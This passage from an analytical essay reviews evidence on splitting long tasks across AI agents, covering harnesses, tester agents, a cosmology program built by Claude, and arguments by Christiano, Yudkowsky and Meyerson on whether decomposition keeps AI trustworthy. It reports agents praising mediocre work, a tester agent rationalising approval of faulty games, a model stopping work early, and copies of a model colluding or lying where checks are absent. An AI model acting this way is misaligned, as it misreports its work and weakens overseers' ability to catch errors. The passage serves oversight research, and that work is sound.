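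| A faulty line survived 41 players | Agents praised mediocre work and missed faults | Have a separate agent test the program |

The chat website's feature list had more than 200 entries, and the first session marked them all as failing. This gave later sessions a clear next task and made it harder for them to stop early. Stopping early wasn't a problem for Relay's players, because they could check their answers on Project Euler.

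The third remedy comes from *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026). Mishra-Sharma had Claude write a program that predicts properties of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. After a few days, Claude's program came within one percent of an established program's results. Mishra-Sharma knew the subject only in outline and could not have written the program in a reasonable time, so the project resembles the sandwiching experiments that Cotra proposed, except that Claude could compare its results with the established program throughout. Even so, Claude tested its work for a while with only one set of inputs and spent hours on mistakes that a specialist would have spotted at once.

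How the work could be divided also depended on the structure of the job. Anthropic had earlier used about 2,000 sessions to build a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. Many agents could work on the compiler in parallel. In the physics program, a small early error alters everything that follows, so Mishra-Sharma thought the job might suit one agent working through the steps in order, with helpers when needed.

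A separate tester was useful but took work to set up. In March 2026 Anthropic described having a game maker built by a single agent and by a group with a planner, a builder and a tester. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The group's game worked, but it cost more than 20 times as much to produce and still had faults. Each setup was run only once, so the comparison gives little evidence of how often the group would do better. At first the tester found real problems but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. An engineer had to read its records and correct its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable.

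The tester could use the finished program as a customer would, but OpenAI's labellers in 2021 did not check the upper-level summaries against the book.

Newer models needed less of this structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic restarted it with a fresh context and notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this and could work in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the building work into separate stages, but kept the planner and the tester. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

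Relay's players might have done better with a feature list, but for many of the Project Euler puzzles, a player needs the main mathematical idea before they can write one. A chat website is easier to divide because anyone who has used one can list what it should do. The remedies in the table therefore work best when the first worker already understands roughly how to divide the job.

### What the workers already knew

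The capability claim now has strong support for tasks with a known procedure. A cheap model can make a million moves without error when the task is split into pieces, though it would almost certainly fail in a single attempt. The evidence is mixed when the model has to find the procedure itself. The model found good splits in chess and logic but poor ones in mathematics and computer science. It succeeded in those last two fields when given hints, so useful splits may exist there.

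These experiments do not settle Yudkowsky's doubt about ideas that take longer to learn than any one worker has. Each call to a modern model starts with no memory of earlier calls, but unlike the workers in his example, the model has already learned calculus, programming and much else. A closer test would be to train a model on texts that leave out some area of mathematics and see whether it could develop that area over many short sessions.

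The evidence for the trust claim is much weaker. Meyerson and colleagues argue that extreme splitting should make AI safer because a call given only one small step has little opportunity to do harm, and people can inspect what it does. They also think running several calls independently would make it harder for agents to collude. These are advantages, but a call that isn't told the purpose of its work can't object to it, as in Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

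Copies of one model can also behave alike without communicating. If training has taught a model to favour a certain kind of wrong answer, all its copies may vote for it. The formula for a perfect run assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. A success rate measured on ordinary moves can't establish that this holds on the one move where a dishonest model would choose to lie.

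Christiano wanted to start with weak, safe agents and add ability through delegation, but the agents in these studies get most of their ability from ordinary training, before they work as a team. Their good or bad behaviour could come from that training too. A team's success therefore doesn't show that delegation preserves good intentions, and it shows even less about what would happen after many rounds of distillation.

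The teams also had checks that won't exist for the tasks amplification is meant for. Meyerson and colleagues could calculate every correct move, Mishra-Sharma had an established program to compare with, and Anthropic's engineer could play the game and see that it was broken. These checks can catch both deliberate and accidental errors. To test how a team does without them, experimenters could secretly instruct one session to plant an error and describe the faulty work as tested in the progress file. They could hide the established program from the other agents, use it themselves to track the error, and count how many sessions build on the faulty work before one notices.
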